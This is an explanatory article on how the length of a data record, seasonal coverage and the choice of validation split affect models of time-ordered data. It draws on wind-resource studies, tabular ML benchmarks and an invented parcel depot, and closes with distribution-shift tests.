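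Averaged over the sites, the bias in mean wind speed stayed within about ±4%. The bias in a turbine's estimated annual energy was roughly double that, because the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. For the mix of wind speeds at these sites, Basse and colleagues' approximation implies that a 1% error in the mean produces an error of about 2.25% in available power. Errors in the variance of wind speed were larger, exceeding 15% in some windows, but affected the energy estimate much less.

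These figures probably understate the error in the unmeasured part of the year. The test year includes the 90 training days, and both methods reproduce the mean of those days by construction. An error of 4% over the full year is therefore about 5.3% over the remaining 275 days. The bias at individual sites also differed from the average bias by about as much as the size of that average.

The direction of the bias may differ with another reference. *Data Efficient Measure-Correlate-Predict Approaches to Wind Resource Assessment for Small-Scale Wind Energy* (Weekes and Tomlin, 2014) tested similar methods at 22 British sites but used other weather stations as references. Basse and colleagues point out that both methods in that study gave more positive errors after summer measurements than after winter ones. A correction such as "subtract 3% if you measured in summer" would therefore need to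 be checked again for each method and reference series.

### Typical windows and bad windows

Weekes and Tomlin had 11 years of data, so they could train on three months and test on ten other years. They moved the window one month at a time, which gave 120 tests per site. Their best method had an average error of 4.8% in mean wind speed and 14% in power density, the power available per square metre of rotor area. When they measured in the best season, the errors fell to 3.6% and 10%. The test years never overlapped with the training window, so these errors include differences between years as well as between seasons.

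A one-month window may be enough on average. In *Evaluating the potential of short-term instrument deployment*, Sheridan, Duplyakin and colleagues (2025) corrected ERA5 wind speeds with 1 to 12 consecutive months of measurements from each of 66 sites in 28 US states, then predicted each site's full record of 3.5 to 23 years. Without correction, ERA5's median error in mean wind speed was 13%. One month of measurements cut it to 6%, three months to 4% and six months to 2–3%. The result from one month was within 4 percentage points of the result from twelve.

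But a developer measures only once and may choose an unrepresentative month, so Sheridan and colleagues also looked at the window with the largest error at each site. They converted wind speeds into the capacity factor, the energy a turbine produces as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power. For this part of the analysis, they excluded eight sites with very little wind.

| Months of site measurements | Median capacity-factor error, worst window at each site | Largest error at any site |
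|---|---|---|
| None (ERA5 alone) | 24% | 89% |
| 1 | 40–47% | 94% |
| 3 | up to 26% | 91% |
| 6 | up to 16% | 82% |
| 12 | up to 9% | 37% |

The ranges and upper limits in the middle column reflect differences between three algorithms. In its worst month, a typical site had an error of more than 40%, so the estimate was considerably worse with the measurements than without them. The median error across all one-month windows was no more than 10%. A record of average length, 11 years, contains about 130 one-month windows, so a developer who picks a month at random is unlikely to get the worst one, but cannot recognise it from the site's wind speeds alone.

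Sheridan and colleagues describe the worst windows as periods when the site's wind correlated poorly with ERA5. These windows also tended to be calm and steady. For one of the algorithms, the typical mean wind speed in the worst month was 4.6 metres per second, compared with 5.8 over all months, and the standard deviation was 2.3, compared with 3.1. A calm month contains few of the strong winds that produce most of a turbine's energy, so the model has to extrapolate to them. July and August together gave the highest wind-speed errors at just over half of the sites.

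### Lines, curves and trees

The three algorithms in the US study were linear regression with several inputs, regression splines (which join curved pieces end to end) and boosted regression trees. Their median errors in the long-term mean were very similar, but their hourly predictions differed considerably in how well they correlated with the measured wind. ERA5 alone had a median correlation of 0.78. With one month of training data, linear regression reached 0.79 and splines 0.77, but boosted trees reached only 0.67. The trees needed seven months of data to reach 0.78.

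A likely reason is that trees give flat predictions outside their training range, so a tree trained in a calm month predicts much the same for a strong wind and a gale. Splines can fail worse because a curve fitted to a narrow range may bend sharply outside it. In the worst one-month windows, the splines' median correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.63 for linear regression. Sheridan and colleagues consider linear regression the least risky of the three when the measurement period may prove unfavourable.

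Trees nevertheless had the smallest average error in capacity factor. Correlation measures whether a model predicts high wind at the right hours, whereas capacity factor depends on how many hours there are at each wind speed over the whole record. Deciding whether a turbine will pay for itself requires an accurate capacity factor. A tree trained on one month would be a poor choice for scheduling a battery for tomorrow evening, which requires accurate hourly predictions.

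### Training on one hour of the day

The daily cycle can cause the same problem within hours. In *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a controller for the traffic lights at one simulated junction. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward, here for shorter queues. The traffic counts came from a real junction in Orem, Utah. The controller trained on variations of the morning peak hour and was tested on that hour and two others.

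| Hour | Vehicles | Average travel time, controller trained on the morning | Average travel time, controller adapted to the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 a.m. | 1,236 | 79 seconds | 76 seconds |
| 2–3 p.m. | 1,251 | 71 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 5–6 p.m. | 1,973 | 102 seconds | 87 seconds |

Drivers took 17% longer with the morning-trained controller than with the adapted one in the evening peak, but were 13% faster at midday. One of the eight movements through the junction (such as turning left from the north) grew from 5% of vehicles in the morning to 23% at midday and 25% in the evening. Evening traffic was also 60% heavier than the morning's. The training scenarios raised the morning volume by at most 44%, so the evening volume was outside their range, while the midday volume was well inside it.

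This is weak evidence that a support gap did more harm than a change of mix. In a second experiment, Taschin and colleagues started from a controller trained at midday. The adapted version took 62 seconds in the midday test, compared with 82 in the first experiment. In the evening peak, the midday-trained controller took 85 seconds and its adapted version took 89. Results for the same hour differed by up to 20 seconds between experiments, so the 15-second loss in the evening peak is not a reliable measure of the bias.

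Tests with artificial traffic on the same simulator gave mixed results too. Taschin and colleagues took a controller trained for one traffic pattern and applied it to two others with about 30% more traffic than the general training set. Its travel times were 12% longer than those of a controller trained for the pattern in one case, and 66% longer in the other. Heavier traffic can make a controller perform much worse, but how much worse seems to depend on the directions the traffic comes from.

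### Length of time or range of conditions

These results make it hard to give a minimum window in months. Six months of data may be enough for a building but too little for a depot, depending on which conditions those months include. An alternative is to look first at the variable that drives the outcome.

*Predicting annual energy use in buildings using short-term monitoring* (Singh, Reddy and Abushakra, 2014) describes dry-bulb temperature analysis, a method for estimating how well a model is likely to predict a building's annual energy use, given the month monitoring starts and how long it lasts. The method needs only outdoor temperatures, which are usually available long before anyone installs a meter. Engineers can use it to find the best two or three months to monitor or, if the starting date is fixed, the shortest period that should suffice. A companion paper, *Predicting annual energy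 use in buildings using short-term monitoring and utility bills* (Singh, Reddy and Abushakra, 2013), examines monitoring periods from two weeks to a full year.

The advantage of a wide range follows from the standard error of a regression slope. With one input, it is

σ ÷ (d√n)

where σ is the typical scatter around the line, d is the standard deviation of the input in the window and n is the number of independent records. Doubling the spread of the input has the same effect as collecting four times as many records. This holds only if the line is the right shape, which is another reason to prefer a wide range: a bend in the relation is visible only if the data extend to both sides of it.

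The invented depot uses 40 kWh a day for each degree below 15 °C. If temperatures in July and August never fall below 15 °C, meter readings from those two months contain no information about heating, even if taken every second. In May and June, the temperature rises from 9 °C to 18 °C, so the same number of readings includes days with and without heating. A model that allows a bend in the relation between temperature and energy use can then estimate the temperature at which heating starts and the energy used per degree. It still has to extrapolate to a December day at 3 °C, and succeeds only because the invented relation stays linear in cold weather.

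Data from May and June don't help model late parcels, because volume stays below 12,000 a day. An analyst who needs both models therefore has to check the coverage of both variables.

A different choice may be better for estimating only an average. Basse and colleagues recommend measuring wind in spring or autumn, when it is closest to its annual mean. The terms u − U and v − V in their formula are then both small, so errors in the slope have little effect. The US results broadly agree. The best single month for estimating mean wind speed was in spring at 35–41% of sites, in autumn at 30–33% and in winter at 21–23%. Spring and autumn also tend to contain a wide range of temperatures, so the two criteria often lead to the same choice.

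For some processes, nobody knows in advance which variable matters. The temperature method, for example, would have revealed the dew-point problem in Texas only if humidity and temperature followed a similar pattern over the year. A window that covers a full year is a reasonable safeguard in such cases, because it contains the seasonal variation of every variable, including unrecorded ones.

### Why the usual minimum is twelve months

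Twelve months is the most common minimum. Basse and colleagues cite wind-industry guidelines that recommend or require a year of measurements. The guidelines come from FGW, a German wind-energy association; the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body; and MEASNET, a network of measurement institutes. For verifying energy savings, Singh and colleagues describe short-term monitoring as an alternative to collecting data for a year.

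There is a mathematical reason for choosing a whole year. Suppose that a quantity follows a regular wave over the year, with amplitude A. If a window lasts L years, its average can differ from the true annual average by at most

A · |sin(πL)| ÷ (πL)

The error is largest when the window is centred on a peak or trough, whatever the window's length.

| Length of window | Largest bias in a simple average, as a share of the seasonal amplitude |
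|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% |
| 3 months | 90% |
| 6 months | 64% |
| 9 months | 30% |
| 12 months | 0% |
| 15 months | 18% |
| 18 months | 21% |
| 24 months | 0% |

Extending the window from one month to three barely reduces the bias, while extending it from six to nine halves it. An 18-month window has a larger bias than a 12-month one because the average counts half of the year twice. A project with 18 months of data should average each calendar month first and then average the twelve results, or include the season in its model. Discarding the extra six months would also remove the bias, but would waste data.

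The table applies to simple averages. Measure-correlate-predict does much better with three months of data because the reference series supplies most of the missing seasonal information. A model of how the outcome depends on its causes may also need less than a year of data if the window covers the full range of those causes.

Forecasting models that estimate the seasonal pattern need more than one cycle of data. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, discuss the bare minimum for three common types. One is seasonal exponential smoothing, which updates its estimates of level, trend and season as new data arrive. The textbook chapter *Know your time series* gives their minimum for this model as 17 monthly or 9 quarterly observations, which is the length of the cycle plus five. That roughly matches the number of quantities the model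 has to estimate: a starting value for each month or quarter, a starting level and trend, and three settings for how quickly to update the estimates.

Seventeen months contain five calendar months twice and the other seven only once. If December is one of the seven, the model cannot separate the part of that December's peak that will return from the part peculiar to that year. Hyndman and Kostenko warn that meeting the minimum does not guarantee a good estimate of the season, and that noisier data require more observations. They give no general table of sample sizes because they consider the published ones too simple.

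The textbook chapter also suggests 24 months for a monthly pattern. The statistics company SAS lets users of its seasonal Winters method, another form of exponential smoothing, start with a single complete cycle, but advises them to have several. An error message from such software is useful evidence that a series is too short, but a series that produces no error may still be too short.

### One year is one draw

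A full year of data removes the bias of an incomplete cycle, but that year may be unusual. According to studies that Basse and colleagues cite, mean wind speed varies by 4–10% from year to year, depending on the site, and the energy in the wind by 6–30%.

Suppose that the true average of each year varies around a long-term mean with variance B, and that individual records vary around their own year's average with variance W. If an analyst has Y complete years and N independent records in total, spread evenly over them, the variance of the overall mean is

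B/Y + W/N

The number of records, N, appears only in the second term, which approaches zero as N grows. B/Y stays the same until the data cover another year. If the standard deviation between years is 5%, the standard error is at least 5% with one year of data, however many records it contains. The minimum falls to 2.5% with four years and 1% with 25.

The next table adds the scatter within a year, with a standard deviation of 50% for individual records.

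| Data | Records | Standard error of the long-term mean |
|---|---|---|
| One year, daily | 365 | 5.6% |
| One year, hourly | 8,760 | 5.0% |
| Four years, daily | 1,460 | 2.8% |
| Four years, hourly | 35,040 | 2.5% |

Four years of daily readings give a much better estimate than one year of hourly readings, with a sixth as many records. The calculation treats hourly readings as independent, which overstates how much information they contain, since the wind at noon is usually similar to that at one o'clock. Years may not be independent either. If several windy years tend to follow one another, four consecutive years contain less information than the formula implies.

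Standard software usually reports only the second part of this error. For the year of hourly data, treating all 8,760 records as independent draws from one population gives a standard error of about 0.5%, a tenth of the true standard error. Splitting the rows at random into training and test sets would not reveal the problem, because both sets would come from the same year.

In the US wind study, the worst 12-month window at each site gave a median capacity-factor error of up to 9%, and the error at one site was 37%, even though those windows covered every season. Sheridan and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis by Miguel and colleagues, in which uncertainty fell by 18%, 29%, 35% and 40% as they added one, two, three and four years of measurements. If the campaign started with one year and differences between years were the only source of error, the formula would give reductions of 29%,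 42%, 50% and 55%. The smaller reductions make sense because extra years do not remove instrument or model errors, and a long reference series has already corrected for some of the difference between years.

A single year also contains no information about how much years differ. Four years give only a very rough estimate. If annual averages are normally distributed and four of them have a standard deviation of 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.8% to 18.6%. Analysts with short records therefore often need an estimate of year-to-year variation from a similar site or business.

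Forecasting next year's value is harder than estimating the long-term mean, because next year will itself differ from the mean. With many records per year and no trend, the standard deviation of the forecast error is √(B + B/Y), where B is the variance between years and Y is the number of years of data. If the standard deviation between years is 5%, the forecast error is 7.1% after one year of data, 5.6% after four and never less than 5%. More years of data soon add little to this forecast, although they continue to improve the estimate of the long-term mean.

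The same reasoning applies to a single phase of the cycle. Suppose the invented depot's average December volume varies between years with a standard deviation of 1,500 parcels a day. The late share then varies by about 3 percentage points from one December to another. A single December's roughly 465,000 parcels therefore count as only one observation of lateness in a typical December, with a standard error of 3 points.

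One December is more useful for learning how lateness depends on volume, because its quiet and busy days differ enough to estimate the slope. If the relation stays the same from year to year, the analysts can apply that slope to the volume they expect next December. They would need several Decembers to check whether the relation holds, for instance after the depot hires new drivers or changes its sorting line.

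## How should time-ordered data be split for validation?

Suppose the invented depot has records for two full calendar years. To measure how well a model predicts, the depot's analysts train it on some of the records and hold out the rest to check its predictions against the actual outcomes. They can use held-out records as a validation set, to choose between models or settings, or as a test set, to estimate the error of the model they finally choose. The errors they can find depend on which records they hold out.

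### Six splits of a two-year calendar

Each character in the table stands for a month, from January to December. T is a month used for training, V is a held-out month, and M is a month with some records in each set. A dash marks an unused month.

| Split | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | `MMMMMMMMMMMM` | `MMMMMMMMMMMM` |
| Single chronological cut | `TTTTTTTTTTTT` | `TTTTTTVVVVVV` |
| Rolling origin, first round | `TTTTTTTTTTTT` | `V-----------` |
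| Rolling origin, last round | `TTTTTTTTTTTT` | `TTTTTTTTTTTV` |
| Blocks with a gap, one round | `TTTTT-VVV-TT` | `TTTTTTTTTTTT` |
| Leave one season out, winter round | `VVTTTTTTTTTV` | `VVTTTTTTTTTV` |
| Same season next year, December | `TTTTTTTTTTTT` | `-----------V` |

A **random split** shuffles the records and holds out, say, a fifth of them for testing. Ordinary cross-validation randomly divides the records into K groups, called folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. The result estimates how well the model would fill in missing records from the same two years. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an investigator looking for fraud among past transactions, for whom a random split is suitable. Someone who wants to stop new fraudulent payments needs a test on later data.

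A random split leaks information because records close in time resemble each other. Suppose the depot's late share varies around its expected value with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the correlation between two days is φ = 0.8 if they are neighbours and φʰ if they are h days apart, because staff and weather change gradually. If the training data include the days on both sides of a held-out day, the best possible prediction (for normally distributed variation) has a typical error of

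σ√((1 − φ²) ÷ (1 + φ²)) ≈ 0.23 points

A real forecast has only past days to work from. Its typical error h days ahead is at least

σ√(1 − φ²ʰ)

which is 0.30 points for the next day and 0.50 for a day one month later. A model that exploits neighbouring days can therefore look about twice as accurate in a random split as it will be a month ahead. With five folds of whole days, about 64% of held-out days have both neighbours in the training set. If the software shuffles individual parcels instead, the training set also contains other parcels from the same day, so even more information leaks.

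With a **single chronological cut**, the analysts train on the first 18 months and test on the last six. This estimates the error of a model trained at the end of June and used until December. The test covers only one starting date and, in this calendar, no spring. Information from the test months can still leak into training through inputs calculated from the whole file, such as scaling limits or each street's average late share. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) avoids this in a flight-delay dataset by calculating each airport's past delay rate only from training flights on earlier days.

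A chronological cut can also overestimate a model's error. If the depot had only one year of data and cut it at the end of September, the training set would contain no December. The model would predict the usual 2% for all three test months, which is right for October and November but 6 points too low for December, so the error would average 2 points. Refitting the model to all twelve months would add a December to its training data, and the 2-point estimate would no longer apply.

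In **rolling-origin validation**, the analysts train on the first year and test on the following January, then add that January to the training data and test on February, and so on for twelve rounds. This estimates the error of a model that the depot retrains every month and uses for one month. If the depot plans its December staffing in September, the test month should start three months after the training data end. Information can leak across every boundary between training and test data, as with a single cut. It also leaks through the analysts' choices. If they try 50 settings and keep the one with the lowest average error over the twelve rounds, that average understates the error on new data.

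*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, explains that the training data may grow with each round or slide forward with a fixed length. With seasonal data, a short sliding window can leave out the season being predicted. For the depot's second December, a six-month sliding window covers only June to November, so the model again predicts 2% instead of 8%. A growing window still includes the first December.

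**Blocks with a gap.** Analysts hold out a continuous stretch, such as July to September, discard a month on either side, and repeat this for the other blocks. The gap removes most of the correlation between the held-out records and the nearest training records. In the example above, the correlation falls to about 0.04 after 14 days. If an input is an average over the past month, the gap should be at least a month long. This split estimates how well the model would reconstruct a missing stretch from the data before and after it. The later records leak information about trends, such as how far a growing volume had risen by the following year. The training set also still contains the same season from the other year.

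In **leave-one-season-out** validation, the analysts remove every winter from the training data, test on those winters, and repeat this for each other season. This estimates the error in a season that the training data lack, and it is the only one of the six splits designed to expose a support gap. Removing only one of the two winters would make this a block test, because the other would remain in the training data. Records from late November may resemble those from early December, so a time gap between the training and test records is useful here too.

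The analysts should report each season separately. If they hold out one calendar month at a time, the depot model's predictions are 6 points too low for December and correct for the other eleven months. The average error is 0.5 points, which hides the December error.

**Same season next year.** The analysts train on the first year and test on December of the second. This estimates how well a model with one December in its training data will predict the next. Little information leaks from the test month into the model if they settle every choice before looking at that month. The split also tests whether the second peak exceeds the training range. If the busiest day has 18,000 parcels instead of 17,000, the true late share is 14%, but a tree trained on the first December can't predict more than 12%, the late share on that month's busiest day.

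### How the split changes the test

The same archive can provide an easy or a hard test, depending on how it is split. In *Deep learning meets tree phenology modeling*, Sainte Fare Garnot, Spafford and colleagues (2024) predicted when trees in Switzerland unfold their leaves and when the leaves change colour, using 67,800 observations dating back to 1951. They split the observations in four ways, each time using about 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

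| What the test set contained | Mean annual temperature, test minus training | Average spring date, test minus training |
|---|---|---|
| Random observations | 0.00 °C | 0.0 days |
| Randomly chosen sites | −0.06 °C | −0.3 days |
| Randomly chosen years | −0.07 °C | +0.4 days |
| The years 2013 to 2022 | +0.91 °C | −4.0 days |

Holding out whole years at random keeps records from the same year out of both the training and held-out data, but it creates almost no shift in climate, because the training data include years before and after the held-out ones. Only the chronological split tests how well a model performs in a warmer decade. Its training data end in 2002 and its validation set covers the next ten years, so its test set also begins about ten years after the training data end.

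In commercial data, the choice of split can change which model looks best. For *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight industrial datasets on subjects such as housing prices, grocery deliveries and the weather. For each dataset, they made three chronological splits by sliding a window through the records, and three shuffled splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. They compared four models: XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees; two neural networks; and TabR, a network that looks up similar training records when it makes a prediction. Each model ran with 15 random starting points per split.

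XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on chronological splits than on shuffled ones for six of the eight datasets. TabR beat the plain neural network on shuffled versions of two datasets, cooking times and insurance offers, and beat XGBoost on shuffled weather data. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may exploit information that leaks through time in a shuffled split. TabR, which looks up similar records, could benefit in the same way, since many of the most similar records come from nearly the same date. Results also generally varied more between runs on the chronological splits.

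At the time, many standard datasets could not be used for this check. In an audit of 100 of them, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues found 11 with some form of leak. Another 53 had no leaks but might drift because their data was collected over time. Only 15 had the timestamps needed for a chronological split.

### For and against cross-validation in forecasting

Forecasters disagree about whether ordinary cross-validation is acceptable for time-ordered data. It uses every record for both training and testing, which helps when records are few. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argue that it is valid for autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own recent values, provided that the model's errors are uncorrelated. A held-out value's neighbours then contain no information about its error beyond what the model already uses. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time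 series forecasting models*, describe the supporting simulation, which used 1,000 artificial series of 200 values from each of three processes. Cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a single chronological cut as long as the model had the right form.

Cerqueira and colleagues make two criticisms of this and similar studies. First, cross-validation used several test folds, while the chronological method used a single cut, so its result depended on what happened to follow that date. Second, the series were stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and correlations over time did not depend on when the observations were made. Parcel volumes at a depot with a peak every December are not stationary.

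They therefore compared the methods on 62 real series as well as on artificial ones. They also gave the chronological methods several test periods. In repeated holdout, for example, the software picks a random date, trains on a stretch before it, tests on a stretch after it, and repeats this with other dates. Cross-validation worked well on the stationary artificial series, but on the real series the most accurate error estimates came from methods that always tested on data from after the training period. Cerqueira and colleagues also cite a study of large Twitter datasets in which the best cross-validation and chronological methods did about equally well. In that study, cross-validation was significantly worse on shuffled records than on continuous blocks.

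One of the artificial processes was seasonal, with a cycle of 12 steps. A series of 200 values covers nearly 17 such cycles, so a random fold contains a few values from every phase and leaves plenty for training. The success of random folds in that setting is weak evidence that they would work on a record shorter than one cycle.

In a review for ecologists, Roberts and colleagues (2017) recommend splitting data into blocks whenever records depend on each other in time or space, even if the model's errors look uncorrelated. They warn that holding out blocks can remove whole ranges of an input from the training set, which forces the model to extrapolate and overestimates its error at interpolation. But if the model will have to extrapolate in use, analysts should deliberately make it do so in validation, for instance by holding out the highest values of an input. Leave-one-season-out validation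 does this by holding out a whole season.

Random folds also leave gaps in the series where values are held out. Many forecasting methods process a series in order, and *Forecasting* notes that they have difficulty with these gaps.

### A random validation set that beat a chronological one

Cai and Ye reported a result in 2025 that seems to contradict the advice to keep records in time order. They used the eight TabReD datasets, whose standard split puts the training records first, the validation records next and the test records last. They kept the same test set but shuffled the earlier records before dividing them into training and validation sets. Averaged over eleven types of model, test performance improved by 2.17% in relative terms, measured as lower error for numerical predictions and higher AUC, a ranking score, for yes-or-no predictions.

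Cai and Ye examined training lag, the time between the last training record and the test period, as a possible cause. Suppose the depot wants to test a model on October to December of its second year. The standard split might train on the first 18 months and validate on July to September, so the newest training record is three months old when the test begins. After shuffling, most of the July-to-September records are available for training.

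To measure this effect separately, they kept the validation and test sets fixed and moved the training set closer to the test period. This improved results by an average of 1.62% across three types of neural network. A model that looks up similar training records improved the most, by 2.19%.

They also tested the effect of what they call validation bias, which occurs when a validation set follows the training data so closely that it is much easier to predict than the test set. They kept the training and test sets fixed and varied the validation set's distance from the training data. Results improved by an average of 0.59% when that distance was closer to the test set's distance from the training data.

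In the third experiment, they validated on records older than the training data instead of newer ones. This made results 0.91% worse, but reducing training lag improved them by 1.62%, so they considered the trade-off worthwhile. They recommend validating on the earliest data and training on everything between it and the test set. This split beat the standard one by 2.18%, almost exactly as much as shuffling did. For the depot, it would mean validating on January to March of the first year and training on the next 18 months.

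The two splits differed more in how much their results varied. Shuffling increased the standard deviation by an average of 154% over the standard split, compared with 17% for Cai and Ye's own split. The 154% figure combines 15 random starting points for each of three shuffles, so it includes variation from redrawing the validation set, which a fixed chronological split doesn't have. That variation matters in practice because an analyst normally shuffles only once. But some of the percentages are large because the standard deviations under the standard split were tiny. The boosted-tree program LightGBM had an average increase of 616%, yet on housing prices its standard deviation rose from 0.0004 to 0.0015, while its average error was about 0.23.

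The gains also varied widely between datasets. With XGBoost, shuffling improved predictions of housing prices by 7.2% and of whether shoppers would take up an offer by 7.6%. It made predictions of loan defaults 2.0% worse and changed the other five results by less than 1%. Housing prices alone account for about three-quarters of the average gain from reducing training lag. Cai and Ye note that records are spread most unevenly over time in the housing and shopping datasets, so their splits are hard to compare fairly because equal numbers of records can cover very different periods.

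On the weather dataset, the one with a clear yearly cycle, moving the training data closer to the test data increased the error for all three networks by 0.6% to 1.2%. This small difference may have occurred because the older records came from a part of the year more similar to the test data.

### Later evidence from larger datasets

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko revisited the question in 2026 with eight datasets, four of them larger versions of TabReD datasets. They varied the training set from 10,000 records to about ten million. For each size, they used one of two validation sets to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. One came from the same period as the training data or, in a web-search dataset, from the same pool of queries. The other resembled the test conditions more closely and, in the time-ordered datasets, came from a later period. The training records were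 the same in both cases, so neither choice had an advantage in training lag.

The choice of validation split usually made little difference to the error on later data when training sets were small, but it could matter a lot from about a million records. As the training set grew, neural networks chosen on same-period validation data kept improving on that period but became worse on later data in several tasks, most clearly for weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM was less affected, with smaller gains or a mild deterioration.

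A further experiment with 95,700 neural networks suggests why. Larger networks did better on test data from the same period as the training data, especially when trained on more records, but on later data, networks with about 100,000 parameters did as well as larger ones for most datasets. Validating on data from the training period therefore tends to select a larger network than the later data justify.

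These results fit with Cai and Ye's. All of their datasets had fewer than 425,000 records, and at that size the choice of validation set may matter little by itself. Shuffling gave their models newer training records, which was probably the main source of the gain. When Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko removed that advantage, same-period validation helped little and was sometimes harmful.

Purucker and colleagues made another comparison in 2026, in a benchmark of 11 models on 142 datasets. For time-ordered data, they test on a fixed period after a cut-off date, then move the date back and repeat, as long as at least half of the original data remain for training. Within each training set, they choose settings by cross-validation on continuous time intervals. Using random folds instead left the ranking of the models unchanged but gave worse results on average. The comparison also includes data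 grouped by customer, hospital or similar units, so the difference does not come from time order alone.

### Choosing a model and estimating its error

The apparent conflict largely disappears when choosing a model is separated from estimating its future error. To choose well, an analyst only needs to rank the models correctly. If a random split estimates two models' errors at 1% and 1.2%, and their errors next year turn out to be 3% and 3.5%, the analyst will still have chosen the better model, although both estimates were far too low. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) likewise treats the ability to identify models' relative performance as important for selection. To budget for late parcels, however, the depot also needs an accurate estimate of the chosen model's error, which the random split put at 1% instead of 3%.

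Cai and Ye used random validation only for model selection. They measured every improvement on a chronologically later test set, so their study does not support quoting a random validation score as the error to expect next season.

Random validation can also lead to choosing the wrong model. In the example with correlated days, a model that looks up neighbouring days has an error of 0.23 points in the best case for a random split, while one that ignores them has an error of 0.50. When predicting a month ahead, both have an error of about 0.50, so the random split would favour the first model for an advantage it will not have in use. The risk is greatest when comparing different types of model, because some use nearby records more than others.

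For the depot, the analysts can reasonably reserve the second year as a test set and choose the settings by rolling-origin evaluation within the first. They can then refit the model with those settings to all the data available before each test month. Refitting brings in the newest records without giving up a later validation set, so it avoids much of the training lag in the standard split. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko also suggest refitting for neural networks, though they did not compare it with the alternatives. Refitting is less straightforward if the analysts use the validation set to decide when to stop training, because they must then fix the length of training in advance.

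The first year contains only one December, so the analysts can't train on one December and validate on another before the test year starts, no matter how many rounds of this procedure they run. They may have to use simple settings for the peak or wait for a third year.

### What a February-to-April file cannot reveal

No split can test a model on conditions that are absent from the file. In the depot's original file, the expected late share is the same every day, so a model that always predicts 2% does well whether the split is random, trains on February and tests on March, or trains on February and March and tests on April. Leaving a gap between the training and test sets doesn't change this. The analysts could follow Roberts and colleagues' suggestion and hold out the busiest days, training on days with 8,000 to 10,000 parcels and testing on days with 10,000 to 11,000. The model would still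 do well, because lateness starts to rise only above 12,000 parcels a day.

A second invented depot has a larger sorting line, and its late share stays at 2% even with 17,000 parcels a day. Its records from February to April could be identical to those of the first depot. Any split, applied to both files, would then give the same scores, because a validation score depends only on the records in the file. Yet the same model would predict the December late share correctly at the second depot and 6 percentage points too low at the first.

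Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko created a similar situation with real weather data. They restricted the training records to late spring 2023, validated on June and tested on July. One model, TabPFN, takes the training records as input for each prediction instead of adjusting its parameters to them. Giving it the June records as well reduced its July error, but adding more spring records eventually increased it. A neural network that used the June records only for choosing settings was generally more stable, and increasing the number of June records from 5,000 to 40,000 made little difference. In both cases, the useful information about summer came from the June validation records.

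The minimum record length depends on the test. These are the minimums for a one-month season, such as the depot's December.

| Test | For December alone | For every month |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one season out | December and enough other months to train on | 12 months |
| Same season next year | 13 months, from one December to the next | 24 months |
| Same season next year, with a separate year for choosing settings | 25 months | 36 months |

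For a three-month season, the figures of 13 and 25 months become 15 and 27. With only 12 months of data, a leave-one-season-out result may reflect a one-off event. With two years of data, analysts can hold out both Decembers and compare the errors.

If the depot recorded continuously from the start of February, it could hold out its first December after 11 months and finish rotating through all twelve months at the end of January. It would need 23 months of data, through the end of its second December, to train on one peak and test on the next.

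## What do distribution-shift tests measure?

A validation split requires outcomes, and analysts can count the depot's late parcels only after they are delivered. A two-sample test can use the inputs alone, so analysts can run it as soon as new records arrive, or on the volumes planned for next December. They choose a window of past data as a reference and calculate a statistic for how much the new data differ from it. Most tests then give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as a shift.

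### Tests on one column

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses cumulative shares. Let F(z) be the share of records with a value of z or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves at any z:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

In the invented depot, every day in the training file has fewer than 12,000 parcels and every December day has more. At z = 12,000, F_old is therefore 1 and F_new is 0, so D is 1, its highest possible value. With 89 training days and 31 December days, any D above about 0.28 is significant at the 5% level.

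D would also be 1 if December's volumes ran from 11,100 to 11,500 parcels, which would not harm the model. D cannot rise further once two sets of values no longer overlap, but the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as they move apart. It is the average distance the old records would have to move to match the new ones, and it is 5,500 parcels for the real December and 1,800 for the hypothetical one.

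The KS test is also poor at detecting a few extreme days among many ordinary ones. Suppose that three of 60 new days exceed 12,000 parcels and the other 57 look like the training file. D is 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.23 for samples of this size. Comparing the three days with the file's maximum volume would reveal the support gap.

With n records on each side, the 5% threshold for D is about 1.358 × √(2/n).

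| Records on each side | 5% threshold for D | Shift in average parcel weight that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | about 300 grams |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | about 30 grams |

The last column assumes normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. A depot that handles 9,500 parcels a day collects 100,000 records in under two weeks, and with that many records, recalibrating the scales could be enough to produce a significant result. The p-value also assumes that records are independent, but parcels from the same day are not.

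Banks and other companies often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. It divides a column into bins and compares the share of records in each:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the old share of bin i and qᵢ the new one. Suppose the depot's small, medium and large parcels move from 50%, 40% and 10% of the total to 10%, 40% and 50%. The medium parcels contribute nothing, and the other two sizes contribute the same amount:

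(0.1 − 0.5) × ln(0.1/0.5) + (0.5 − 0.1) × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.644 + 0.644 ≈ 1.29

This is well above 0.2, which Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, describes as the standard industry threshold for an alarm.

The formula fails when a bin is empty, because it then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. If the depot sorts its days into those with up to 12,000 parcels and those with more, the second bin is empty in the training file. A common remedy is to replace the empty bin's share with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen.

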